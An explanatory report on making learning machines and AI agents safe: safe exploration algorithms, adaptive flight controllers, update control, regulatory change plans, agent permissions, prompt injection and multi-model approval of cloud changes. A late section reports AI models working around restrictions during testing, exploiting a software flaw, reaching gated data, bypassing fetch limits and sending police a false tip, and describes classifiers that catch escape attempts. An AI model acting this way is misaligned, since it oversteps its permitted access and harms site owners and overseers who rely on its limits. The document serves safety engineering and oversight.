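| Locked model, retrained offline | Nothing, until someone approves a new version | All the original claims, while conditions stay the same |
| Learning in operation within fixed limits | Some parameters, within set ranges or behind a safety filter | Claims that hold for every permitted version |
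| Unrestricted learning in operation | Any parameter, by any amount | Claims about the parts that do not learn |

A locked model is the easiest to assess, but adapting it to new conditions is slow because each new version must be retrained and tested. If a tractor's steering is damaged on Monday, a version that is ready by Friday will probably come too late to help much.

Fixed limits can apply to the parameters or to the actions. The port might let a tractor adjust one steering setting between 0.8 and 1.2, and test the whole range beforehand. Or it might let a network change freely behind a backup or filter that keeps the tractor's actions within limits. The filter or backup's guarantee still holds after an update because it doesn't depend on how the network produces its commands. But the guarantee covers only the limits, so the tractor could still learn to drive so badly that the backup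 stops it forty times an hour.

Unrestricted learning removes even this protection if it can alter the monitor. Allowing that seems very hard to justify for a machine that can kill someone.

### Trying new settings safely

An agent that learns in operation has to try things it has never done, and some of them may be dangerous. *Safe exploration* means choosing only trials that are very probably safe.

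Suppose a tractor may tune its steering gain, which determines how sharply it corrects a drift from the centre of its lane. If the gain is too low, the tractor wanders, and if it is too high, the trailer swings. After each lap, the software calculates a score, and any score below zero is unacceptable.

A statistical model called a *Gaussian process* uses the laps so far to estimate the score for every gain, including those the tractor has not tried. For a gain *a*, it gives a best estimate *μ*(*a*) and an uncertainty *σ*(*a*), which grows with distance from the gains already tried. These give two bounds:

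- lower bound: *l*(*a*) = *μ*(*a*) − *βσ*(*a*)
- upper bound: *u*(*a*) = *μ*(*a*) + *βσ*(*a*)

The number *β* sets how cautious the agent is. With *β* = 2, the model might give:

| Gain | Best estimate | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 3.3 | No |

A gain of 1.4 has the highest estimate, but its lower bound is below zero, so the tractor tries 1.2 first. If that lap goes well, the model's uncertainty about nearby gains falls. The estimate for 1.4 might become 1.7 with an uncertainty of 0.5. Its lower bound would then be 0.7, so the tractor could try 1.4.

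The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which dates from 2015. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, adapted it for its first use on a real robot. Their version works like this:

1. Start with a setting known to be safe, even if it performs poorly.
2. Calculate the bounds for every setting and keep those whose lower bound passes.
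3. Among these, find the settings that might be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
4. Also find the settings that might enlarge the safe set. A setting qualifies if a result at its upper bound would make some other setting pass.
5. Try whichever of these settings is the most uncertain, add the result to the model and return to step 2.

Step 4 matters because the best setting may lie outside the region that passes at first. An agent that looked only for high scores might never reach it.

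Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains on a small four-rotor drone, which had to move one metre sideways and settle within five seconds. They divided the gains into 10,000 combinations and deliberately included some that would certainly crash the drone. They set the safety threshold relative to the starting controller's performance, but not equal to it, because with an equal threshold the algorithm could never have accepted a neighbouring setting.

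None of the drone's 30 trials fell below the threshold, and the final controller was much faster and smoother than the first. An ordinary optimiser, which selects trials for the information they provide without regard to safety, would have started with a combination that made the drone unstable.

Thirty successes are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. "Safe" also meant only that the drone performed well enough, on the reasonable assumption that an unstable drone would perform badly. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that engineers can add separate limits, for example on the drone's position.

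### When the bounds are wrong

Even if the model is right, a setting exactly at the edge of the safe set has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe when *β* = 2. Thirty independent trials at the edge would have about a 50% chance of including at least one unsafe setting, or about 4% with *β* = 3. These figures are pessimistic because most real trials are further inside the safe set.

A wrong model is more serious. Suppose the tractor steers well at gains of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, but at 1.3 the trailer sways and the score drops sharply. A model that assumes the score changes smoothly could give high confidence that 1.3 is acceptable.

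The theory behind SafeOpt provides a value of *β* that covers every setting and trial at once. To calculate it, engineers need an upper limit on the function's *RKHS norm*, a single number that reflects how large the function can be and how sharply it can vary. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that engineers currently cannot derive this limit from reasonable prior knowledge in practical cases. The agent may try unsafe settings if the limit is too low, and a limit that is far too high makes the bounds so wide that no new setting passes and the agent gets stuck.

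In practice, most engineers just choose 2 or 3. According to Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, this often invalidates the guarantee, though it may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. They also cite a team that reported safety violations caused by wrongly specified model settings. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice as long as safety relies on a limit for the norm.

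Engineers can instead rely on an assumption they can judge for themselves, such as a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose a gain of 1.0 scored 1.0, the measurement may be wrong by 0.1, and the score can change by at most 5 for each unit of gain. The true score at 1.0 is then at least 0.9, and every gain from 1.0 to 1.18 is safe because the true score cannot fall below 0.9 − 5 × 0.18 = 0. This assumption is easier to discuss with someone who knows tractors, but it can also be wrong. If the score can change by 12 per unit, a gain of 1.1 might score −0.3.

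Other researchers have tried to repair the original method. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data, with a statistical guarantee. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles measurement errors that are sometimes very large or that vary between settings, which most versions of the method assume don't occur. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann tested this approach on a simulated robot arm.

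The machine can also change while the agent learns. A controller gain that was safe in June may be unsafe in November, when the tyres have worn. Stenger and colleagues describe two remedies. The agent can model how fast old results lose their value, or it can discard them. If it discards them, it also loses its evidence about which settings are safe, so it needs a starting setting that is still safe on worn tyres.

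### Learning on physical machines

SafeOpt can tune a few settings, but not the thousands of weights in a neural network. Newer methods therefore learn a model of how the machine moves and use it to predict whether a whole course of action will be safe.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, SOOPER, on a small remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. It started with a cautious driving policy, trained in a simulator, that also served as its backup.

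SOOPER gives each run a budget for *cost*, a number that rises when the car does something unsafe. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the budget is 10 and the car has used 4, it may take an action with a predicted cost of 5. If the prediction is 7, the cautious policy takes over. The prediction includes a penalty for uncertainty, which shrinks as the car's model improves, so the car can take more actions within the budget.

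To reduce how often the car needed its backup, the researchers trained the new policy in simulated runs that ended whenever the backup would have taken over. The new policy was then credited with only the reward the cautious policy could expect from that point. In five repeats on the real car, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and met the cost limit throughout.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a different check on a similar car. The method keeps several models that all fit the data and requires a new policy to meet the cost limit in every one. For example, if the limit is 5 and five models predict costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, the policy fails because one model predicts 9, even though the average is only 4.2. The car stayed within its limit in three repeats, while a version that used only the average had higher costs during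 training.

The proofs for both methods assume a safe starting policy and a model with accurate uncertainty estimates. They concern the expected total cost of a run, so they don't rule out an occasional bad collision. Somebody also has to put the car back at the start after every run. The results from three or five repeats with a small car and some tyres are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the safety of a loaded tractor near people.

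In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug a USB connector into a circuit board without pressing too hard or touching forbidden areas. Before each movement, a network estimates the risk and its own uncertainty about the risk. If either is too high, a recovery policy moves the arm away. They trained this policy beforehand on 200 examples of a person steering the arm out of trouble.

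| Method | Unsafe events in three hours of training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery when the predicted risk is high | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery when the risk or the uncertainty is high | 15 | 83% |

These are averages of three training sessions. SEVI made the arm safer and better at its task, but the arm still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes. When the researchers added distracting objects and moved cables, the network recognised only 57% of the unsafe attempts. Shithil and Liu do not claim to guarantee zero violations. A scratched circuit board is acceptable while the arm learns, so the method is useful there, but the same rate of unsafe events would rule it out for most work near people.

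### Two aircraft that adapted in flight

Aircraft designers used self-adjusting controllers long before modern machine learning. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, flew from the lower atmosphere to the edge of space. Control surfaces have much more effect in thick air than in thin, so no single controller gain suited the whole flight. The third X-15 therefore carried an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. It raised its gains until the controls began a small, rapid oscillation, which showed that the gains were near their highest usable values, and then lowered them slightly.

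On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew this aircraft to 266,000 feet. An electrical disturbance degraded the controls early in the flight. The aircraft drifted off its heading, apparently because Adams misread an instrument, and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He got out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving steeply, with enough height left to recover.

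The MH-96 then drove the aircraft into a violent pitching oscillation, and it did not reduce its pitch gain as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. The accident board attributed the spin to Adams's distraction, his misreading of an instrument and possible vertigo, and it attributed the break-up to the MH-96.

It was the aircraft's 65th flight. Even if the previous 64 had all been trouble-free, they would have supported only a claim of at most one failure in about 21 flights. More importantly, they included nothing like a dive out of a high-speed spin, so they could not show whether the rule for lowering the gain would work in one.

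In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight. The network added corrections to a conventional controller's commands to help the pilot keep control after damage or a failure, when there is no time to approve a new version.

NASA limited the network's authority with a *floating limiter*, a window around the network's correction. The window followed the correction only slowly, so a sudden jump would hit its edge. If the correction stayed at the edge for too long, or left a fixed outer range, the system disengaged and the aircraft returned to its conventional controls.

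To test the network, engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the moving surfaces at the tail, and asked pilots to fly in formation with the learning on and off. With learning on, the aircraft's pitch response generally improved, but in roll the aircraft tended towards *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot and the aircraft keep overcorrecting each other. The limiter could stop the network from doing something drastic, but a network well inside the window could still make the aircraft harder to fly.

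The MH-96 had to detect from its own signals that its gain was too high, and nothing overrode it in time. The F-15 instead had a limiter that applied fixed rules to the network's output, whatever the network had learned.

### Controlling an update

Most learning agents will use locked models for some time, so their safety after release depends on how the developer handles each new version. The port could require these steps:

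1. **Freeze the candidate.** The developer records its weights, training data and settings, so that everyone tests the same thing.
2. **Run regression tests.** These repeat the tests that the old version passed.
3. **Run it in the background.** The new version receives live camera images, but the old one drives. Engineers study the cases where their commands differ.
4. **Release it to a few machines.** The rest of the fleet keeps the old version.
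5. **Monitor it against figures agreed beforehand.** The port decides in advance what would make it stop the release.
6. **Keep the old version ready.** If the new one does badly, the port returns to it.

Regression tests should compare individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old version passes 950 of 1,000 situations and the new one passes 960. The new version may have fixed 30 failures and introduced 20. If the new failures all involve people walking behind trailers, the port should reject the new version despite its higher score.

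Running the new version in the background is safe, but it cannot show what would have happened if that version had been in control. If it had turned earlier, for example, the camera would have seen a different view, which the network might have handled badly.

A limited release also provides less evidence than it seems to. One tractor working for two weeks drives 224 hours. If it has no failures, the port can claim only that the failure rate is at most about one in 75 hours. More common events are more informative. If the safety filter normally corrects a tractor once an hour, the port should expect about 224 corrections, and 300 would be hard to explain by chance unless the corrections came in clusters.

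Undoing an update works only if the old version still suits the conditions. Going back to a version trained on June images may cause new problems in November. The developer also has to restore any maps or sensor settings that changed with the update.

Monitoring can miss faults that software corrects automatically. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a report by the US Institute for Defense Analyses, describes a bug in the Boeing 787's transponder software. Developers had built a check for misaligned data into the routine that corrected the misalignment. Nobody monitored that routine, so developers did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. In the port, a filter that silently corrects a worsening network could hide the decline in the same way.

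### Approving changes in advance

If a regulator has to approve each update from the beginning, a maker may leave a known fault in place to avoid the paperwork. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, and it reviews both together. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

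The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in final form in August 2025. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain. An invented program that looks for strokes in brain scans shows how the parts fit together:

| Part of the plan | Example |
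|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retrain the program to read images from new models of scanner |
| The method for developing, testing and introducing them | Test on 500 new scans from three hospitals, and release only if the program finds at least 95% of strokes |
| An assessment of their effects | Better results on new scanners, with a risk of worse results on old ones, which the maker will test separately |

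The plan could not cover a change that made the program look for tumours, because that would be a new use and would need a new application.

Caption Guidance is an early example of an authorised device with a plan of this kind, which its maker used to cover future modifications. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by guiding how they move the probe. The FDA authorised it in February 2020.

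The approach is better than an informal promise to test well because the maker must choose the pass mark before seeing the results. But the tests can find only the problems that someone thought to test for. Repeated attempts also make the tests less reliable. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker trains 20 inadequate versions and tests them independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each.

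The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A *substantial modification* normally requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

The European rule explicitly mentions learning in operation, but it may involve less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews every plan, whereas under the AI Act the providers of many high-risk systems assess their own systems, so an authority might not examine the list of planned changes beforehand.

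When the Act was adopted in 2024, its requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The Act leaves aircraft and road vehicles mostly to their own regulators.

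Aviation regulators are more cautious about learning in operation. EASA's 2024 guidance covers an initial set of techniques, in which the model finishes learning before approval and does not change afterwards. EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 also covers reinforcement learning and was open for comment until 12 August. This addition does not necessarily include learning in operation, which the FAA still treats as a research topic.

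This caution makes sense for an airliner's flight controls, but applying it to every component would be excessive. An aircraft could learn how fast its brakes wear, for example, and use the result only to suggest an earlier inspection. The regulators could start with cases like this, where the learned value can only add a safety margin.

### Licensing an agent in stages

The FDA's plan starts from a list of expected changes. Tate and colleagues suggested a broader scheme, modelled on driver licensing, for military systems whose changes nobody can list. A driving licence gives someone permission, based on enough evidence, to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes, but it does not prove that they will never crash. A licence for a machine would likewise cover particular missions in particular conditions.

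They give the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own routes. Strong wind pushes it off course and also makes it misjudge its speed, which is especially dangerous near trees and buildings. Its licence could grow like this:

| Stage | Wind | Terrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Flat and open |
| 2 | Strong | Flat and open |
| 3 | Light | With obstacles |
| 4 | Strong | With obstacles |

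The authority would license stages 2 and 3 separately, because success in each does not show that the drone can handle wind and obstacles together. It could also license the drone to operate under close human control before licensing it for full autonomy.

The drone could enter service at stage 1 if that was useful enough, and its flights would supply evidence for the later stages. To judge those flights, engineers would need a *normative oracle*, a standard for scoring behaviour and a method for applying it. Scoring behaviour is often easier than deciding what to do. For example, it is easy to see that a vehicle got stuck on rough ground, even though choosing a good path beforehand may have been hard.

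If the drone kept learning, it would undergo regression tests at set intervals or after particular events. The results could widen or narrow its licence. If they narrowed it, engineers might restore the drone to its state when it first entered service. A growing gap between its decisions and the oracle's standard could trigger a recall.

The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends some of the same practices, including testing repeatedly, building up evidence over time and continuing to validate the system. It also warns that AI components whose workings nobody can inspect perform unpredictably in untested situations.

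The main difficulty is that a good record is evidence only about the version of the agent that produced it. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues state that a system that continues to learn is unlikely to keep the performance and limitations it had when first certified. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a drone is safe, and thinks each update has a 90% chance of leaving its safety unchanged. If the assessor runs no new tests and gives no credit for the possibility that the drone is still safe after a change, confidence falls to about 86% after one update and 33% after ten.

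The comparison with drivers is weakest here. An examiner can learn a lot from a half-hour driving test because people resemble each other. Someone who can stop for a child can almost certainly stop for a child in a red coat, and will still be able to after learning to park. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network. An update can also change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight, whereas people change slowly.

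Evidence about the brakes, sensors and backup controller is still valid after an update if the update did not change them and the operating conditions are the same. The authority could therefore base the limits of a licence mainly on the parts that do not learn, and require new evidence from the current version before adding a new task or a harder environment to the licence. Tate and colleagues wanted a theory of how to combine old and new evidence, so that developers would not have to start again after every change. In 2016 they judged that the available methods were not good enough to support putting autonomous systems that learn into service.

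## Permissions for software agents

A software agent can act on any system that accepts its login, whereas the port's tractor can only affect places it can reach. Developers build many of these agents on a *language model*, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and connect the model to tools such as an email account, a database or a web browser. The model writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "pay €1,840 to supplier 117", and ordinary software carries it out.

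Suppose the port uses such an agent to pay its suppliers. Its bounds of authority might look like this:

| Question | The port's instruction |
|---|---|
| Which data may it read? | Invoices, purchase orders and the supplier list, but not payroll |
| Which actions may it take? | Pay invoices that match an order and email suppliers about them, but never change bank details |
| For whom? | The accounts clerk who made the request |
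| Up to what cost? | €2,000 per invoice without approval, and €10,000 a day in total |
| For how long? | 15 minutes per request |

The port needs software outside the model to enforce these limits, because the model might misread or fail to follow limits that are only written in its instructions. An invoice could also contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction. Attackers plant such text, a technique known as *prompt injection*.

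### Following one invoice

A clerk asks the agent to pay €1,840 for tractor tyres. The request could go through these steps:

1. The agent signs in with its own account instead of the clerk's, so that other systems can tell them apart.
2. The port's login system gives the agent a *delegated credential*. This is a digital pass that names the clerk, the agent, the invoice, the spending limit and the expiry time, with a signature that reveals any alteration.
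3. The model reads the invoice and the order, then writes a tool call with the supplier, amount and bank account.
4. A separate program checks the call against the credential and the port's rules.
5. If the rules require it, a person approves or rejects the call.
6. A payment service, which alone holds the bank login, sends the money.
7. Each system records what it did in a log that the agent cannot edit.

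The credential follows the principle of *least privilege*, which is that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its current task. The agent may do only what the clerk, the agent and the request all have permission for:

*A* = *A*_clerk ∩ *A*_agent ∩ *A*_request

If the clerk may pay up to €5,000 and the agent up to €2,000, the agent can pay this one invoice only if it is for €2,000 or less. The formula has to include the clerk's permissions because otherwise an employee who has no right to pay suppliers could get the agent to do it.

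In step 4, the program checks that the payment is no more than 2,000 and keeps the day's total at or below 10,000, that the bank account matches the supplier list, that nobody has already paid the invoice, and that the credential is still valid. These checks are more reliable than the tractor's, because the program receives the exact amount instead of a distance that may be wrong by half a metre.

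An invoice for €2,600 would go to a person for approval. The approver should see the tool call itself, because the model's summary might leave something out. The approval should also apply only to that exact call. The port can enforce this with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the call that changes if any detail changes. If the agent alters the amount after approval, the hash no longer matches and the payment service refuses the call.

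The port should choose the threshold carefully. He and Yu (2026) warn in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly.

### Rules that check the request

A common way to check tool calls is with a *policy engine*, a program that compares each request with fixed rules. One widely used engine, Open Policy Agent, has its own rule language, Rego. He and Yu wrote Rego rules for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, meaning rented servers, databases and networks. In plain English, they include:

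- Reject the deletion of a database table if the request does not name a backup.
- Reject any change that opens an administrator's entry point to the public internet.
- Reject any grant of every permission on every resource.

A reviewer can read such rules and test them like conventional software. But the rules apply only to the fields in the request, so a request to delete a table satisfies the first rule if it names a backup, even if the backup is damaged.

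He and Yu give an example of a mistake that fixed rules can miss. An agent has to free up disk space and finds a backup folder named "active". It assumes the name means the backups are still in progress and deletes the contents, which are the database's only usable restore points. The agent has permission to delete files there, and the command is correctly written.

### Collective approval of cloud changes

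He and Yu's proposal, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (SQA), has a group of other language models judge each change before it happens:

1. The agent submits an *execution contract*, which states the change it wants to make, together with a record of what it observed, which tools it used and why it wants the change.
2. Software scores how serious a mistake could be and selects two, four or seven *validators*. These are language models from different families, with different roles such as security auditor or database administrator.
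3. Each validator examines the proposal in isolation, with a read-only copy of the relevant data, and returns a signed vote.
4. A separate program, the *gate*, checks the votes and carries out the change.

Neither the agent nor the validators have credentials to change anything themselves. Each vote includes the hashes of the contract and the evidence, so nobody can reuse it for a different change.

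The contract is a structured text file. He and Yu give an example for cleaning up old backups:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Target | The storage volumes that hold a database's backups |
| Action | Delete files from the historical folder, with a threshold of 30 days |
| Conditions that must hold afterwards | Restorable backups exist, and the database is online |

The first condition's name refers to restorable backups, but its formula counts storage volumes. If the agent deleted every file, the volumes would remain and the condition would still be true. A validator might notice this problem, but could not do so from the formula alone.

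The seriousness score *R* runs from 0 to 1:

*R*_base = max(*B* × *P*, *γI*, *λD*)

*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*_base)(1 − *ηU*)

*B* is how much of the infrastructure the change affects, *P* the level of privilege it needs, *I* how irreversible it is and *D* how sensitive the data are. *U* is higher when the evidence is thin or out of date. The operator chooses the weights *γ*, *λ* and *η*.

The maximum prevents low scores on some dangers from diluting a high score on another. If *γ* = 0.9, a deletion that nobody can undo has a base score of at least 0.9, even if it affects little else. Missing evidence raises the score even for minor changes. With *η* = 0.4 and *U* = 0.5, the score for a restart rises from a base of 0.05 to 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24.

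To approve a change, SQA multiplies each approving validator's weight by its confidence, and the sum must reach a threshold that rises with *R*. Suppose four validators each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2.5. If three approve with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the total is 2.6 and the change passes. But some roles have a veto, so a confident rejection from a backup specialist could still block it. The software adjusts each confidence figure using the validator's past accuracy instead of relying on the model's own estimate.

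### How well it worked

He and Yu tested SQA on 500 invented changes to databases, access permissions, network security and Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. They used 100 of these to tune the system and left out a further 30 with no clear right answer. The results come from the other 250 safe changes and 120 unsafe ones, each tested five times:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
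|---|---|---|
| Fixed Rego rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| A model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| SQA | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The fixed rules rejected the fewest safe changes but approved over a third of the unsafe ones. SQA rejected only slightly more safe changes and approved almost no unsafe ones.

This result is promising, but the comparison with identical copies exaggerates the benefit of variety. The copies were all of a small, fast model, while the mixed group could draw on two of the most capable types of model. In a fairer comparison, He and Yu removed only the requirement for variety, and SQA then approved 6.9% of unsafe changes.

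The 0.3% is also less certain than it looks. It represents about 2 approvals in 600 trials, but those trials covered only 120 different unsafe changes. He and Yu give an upper limit of 0.8%. Even with no approvals in 120 independent cases, however, the upper limit on the approval rate would be 2.5% at 95% confidence.

As with the tractors' alarms, most rejections in real use would probably be mistaken. If only 10 in every 1,000 changes were unsafe, SQA would stop almost all 10 but also reject about 31 safe ones.

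He and Yu measured individual changes, not whether agents finished their tasks. If a task needed ten safe changes and wrongful rejections were independent, all ten would pass about 73% of the time with SQA, 81% with the fixed rules and 40% with a model reviewing its own proposals.

SQA's median delay was 1.45 seconds with two validators and 4.12 seconds with seven. These delays are acceptable for changing a database's settings but far too long for directing network traffic.

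SQA's greatest weakness is that its validators may all make the same mistake. In a simulation where their errors were fully correlated, SQA approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. Models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, and all of them read material that could contain planted instructions. A validator's accuracy can also change when a company updates its model, so the operator has to keep measuring it.

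He and Yu generated the test cases from templates and checked the labels themselves, so a trial on real changes would be much stronger evidence. Both work at OpenKedge.io, and SQA is part of the OpenKedge system. They say operators need an emergency override that people can use, with strong identity checks and a review afterwards.

### What carries over from physical machines

He and Yu compare SQA to the Simplex architecture. SQA's gate guarantees that no change happens without the required votes, whichever model the agent uses. This guarantee holds only if every change must pass through the gate. If the agent also has an old administrator password, it can make changes without any votes.

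Simplex also guarantees that the machine will stay safe, which is much harder with software. No equation like the one for the braking car predicts what happens after an agent deletes a file, because the result depends on who needed the file. It is also impractical to list every possibility, as the shield for the hot-water tank did with 602 combinations. An agent with 30 tools can make 24.3 million different sequences of five calls, without counting differences in amounts, recipients and files.

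Whether a tool call does harm also depends on facts outside the call. A €1,840 payment for tyres is correct if the tyres arrived and a loss if the invoice is fake, but the agent makes the same call in both cases. The policy check can therefore show that the agent had permission to pay, but not that paying was safe.

One advantage of software agents is that they can often stop without causing harm, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. An unpaid invoice, for example, can usually wait until the morning. But if an agent changes a password and stops before updating the programs that use it, those programs lose access.

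Engineers can also make many actions reversible, for example by holding each payment for a day before sending it or by moving deleted files to a recycle bin. A state from which people can restore the data is roughly the software version of a state in the safe set. This doesn't work for every action. For example, nobody can undo an email once the recipient has read it.

### Permitted actions that add up

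The port's limit of €10,000 a day still allows the agent to spend €200,000 over 20 working days. The port can fix this with a monthly limit or a limit for each supplier, because software can easily keep running totals.

Combinations of different actions are harder to control. The agent is allowed to read purchase orders, which contain suppliers' prices, and to email suppliers about their invoices. Together, these permissions would let it send one supplier's prices to a competitor. Once the agent has read a price, the port could block it from sending email for the rest of that request. But the agent may need to read a price and then email the supplier to query an incorrect invoice, so a person would have to approve those emails.

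Several agents can also cause harm together even when each acts reasonably. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe this problem in telephone and data networks. One controller may use more resources to increase speed while another cuts resources to save energy, and the service gets worse. They suggest recording the assumptions behind each decision and rechecking them when conditions change. This is still a research proposal with an initial design.

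SQA partly solves the problem by cancelling votes if the system changes before the gate acts on them. But to avoid long queues, it tracks changes separately in different parts of the infrastructure. Suppose a company keeps two backups in separate parts, and two agents each propose deleting one because the other exists. The validators for each proposal could reasonably approve it, and neither deletion would cancel the votes for the other. The company would lose both backups unless the gate checked, just before each deletion, that another copy still existed.

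### When agents did not respect limits

An agent that meets a restriction may look for another way to finish its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models did this, or took other actions they should not have taken. The restrictions involved were of several kinds:

- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw.
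- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It reached data that required payment or an access code.
- It got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

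Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip, saying that it might have information about a homicide. A public tip form is meant to accept messages from strangers, so a rule based only on technical access would have allowed this one. Logs are also much less useful if nobody checks them promptly. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident.

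In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached real-world systems during safety testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left its test environment connected to the internet. The developers could have checked for a connection beforehand by running a script that tried to reach an outside website and cancelled the evaluation if it succeeded.

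Anthropic later identified two recurring problems in its incidents. Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would sometimes take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. The company also signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier, separate from the acting model, that checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

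Ending the task after a blocked attempt matters because the agent could otherwise keep trying. Suppose a classifier has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, and any attempt it misses succeeds. An agent allowed ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting through. If the first blocked attempt ends the task, the chance is 10%. In practice, attempts of the same kind may all escape the classifier, so the port should still keep valuable credentials out of the agent's reach.

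### Failing a task instead of working around the rules

Developers can also try to train models to stop when they meet a restriction. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so there is no evidence yet of how well models trained on it would follow this rule.

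If the port's agent needed a supplier's statement from a website that charged for access, the rule would require it to stop and leave the invoice unpaid. The rule would also cover limits that no software enforces, such as an unwritten expectation that nobody sends false tips to the police. But it works only if the model detects that a limit applies. A model that mistakes a real task for a simulation might not follow the rule. The port needs both the rule and the gate, because the gate would still block a forbidden payment in that case.

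Training also has to reward a model for stopping at a restriction rather than working around it. Suppose a model earns 1 point for finishing a task and 0 for stopping, and the developer detects 10% of workarounds and gives those no points. A workaround that always finishes the task then earns 0.9 points on average, before any penalty. The penalty for each detected workaround would have to exceed 9 points to make stopping the better choice. If stopping correctly earned half a point, a penalty of just over 4 would be enough. However, the model might then stop too readily, so the developer should give the half point only when a real restriction blocked the task.

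When the agent stops, it should also report which limit it reached. The clerk can then pay for the statement, ask the supplier for a copy, or ask someone with the authority to change the limit.

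## Building the case that the agent is acceptably safe

Before the port's tractors start work, the safety manager has to decide whether the tests, proofs, monitors and limits together justify treating the tractors as safe. Test reports alone are not enough, because they don't show why the tests matter or what they leave out.

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators and standards in nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require such cases, usually called *safety cases* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025).

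### A small case for the tractor

The port's case might have these parts:

- The *claim* is that a tractor will hit a person at most once in a million hours. For twenty tractors working 16 hours a day, that is about once in eight and a half years.
- The *context* is the yard, the permitted hours and weather, and one locked version of the software.
- The *argument* explains why several smaller claims, taken together, establish the main one.
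- The *evidence* is the test results, proofs and records that support the smaller claims.
- An *assumption* is something the case takes as true. Here, the port assumes that somebody gets in a tractor's way once in every 20 hours of driving.
- A *defeater* is a doubt that would undermine part of the case if it turned out to be right.

Under that assumption, people get in the way 50,000 times in a million hours. If the sensors miss at most one person in 100,000, the port should expect at most half a collision from missed people in that time. The other half of the allowance covers everything else that could go wrong.

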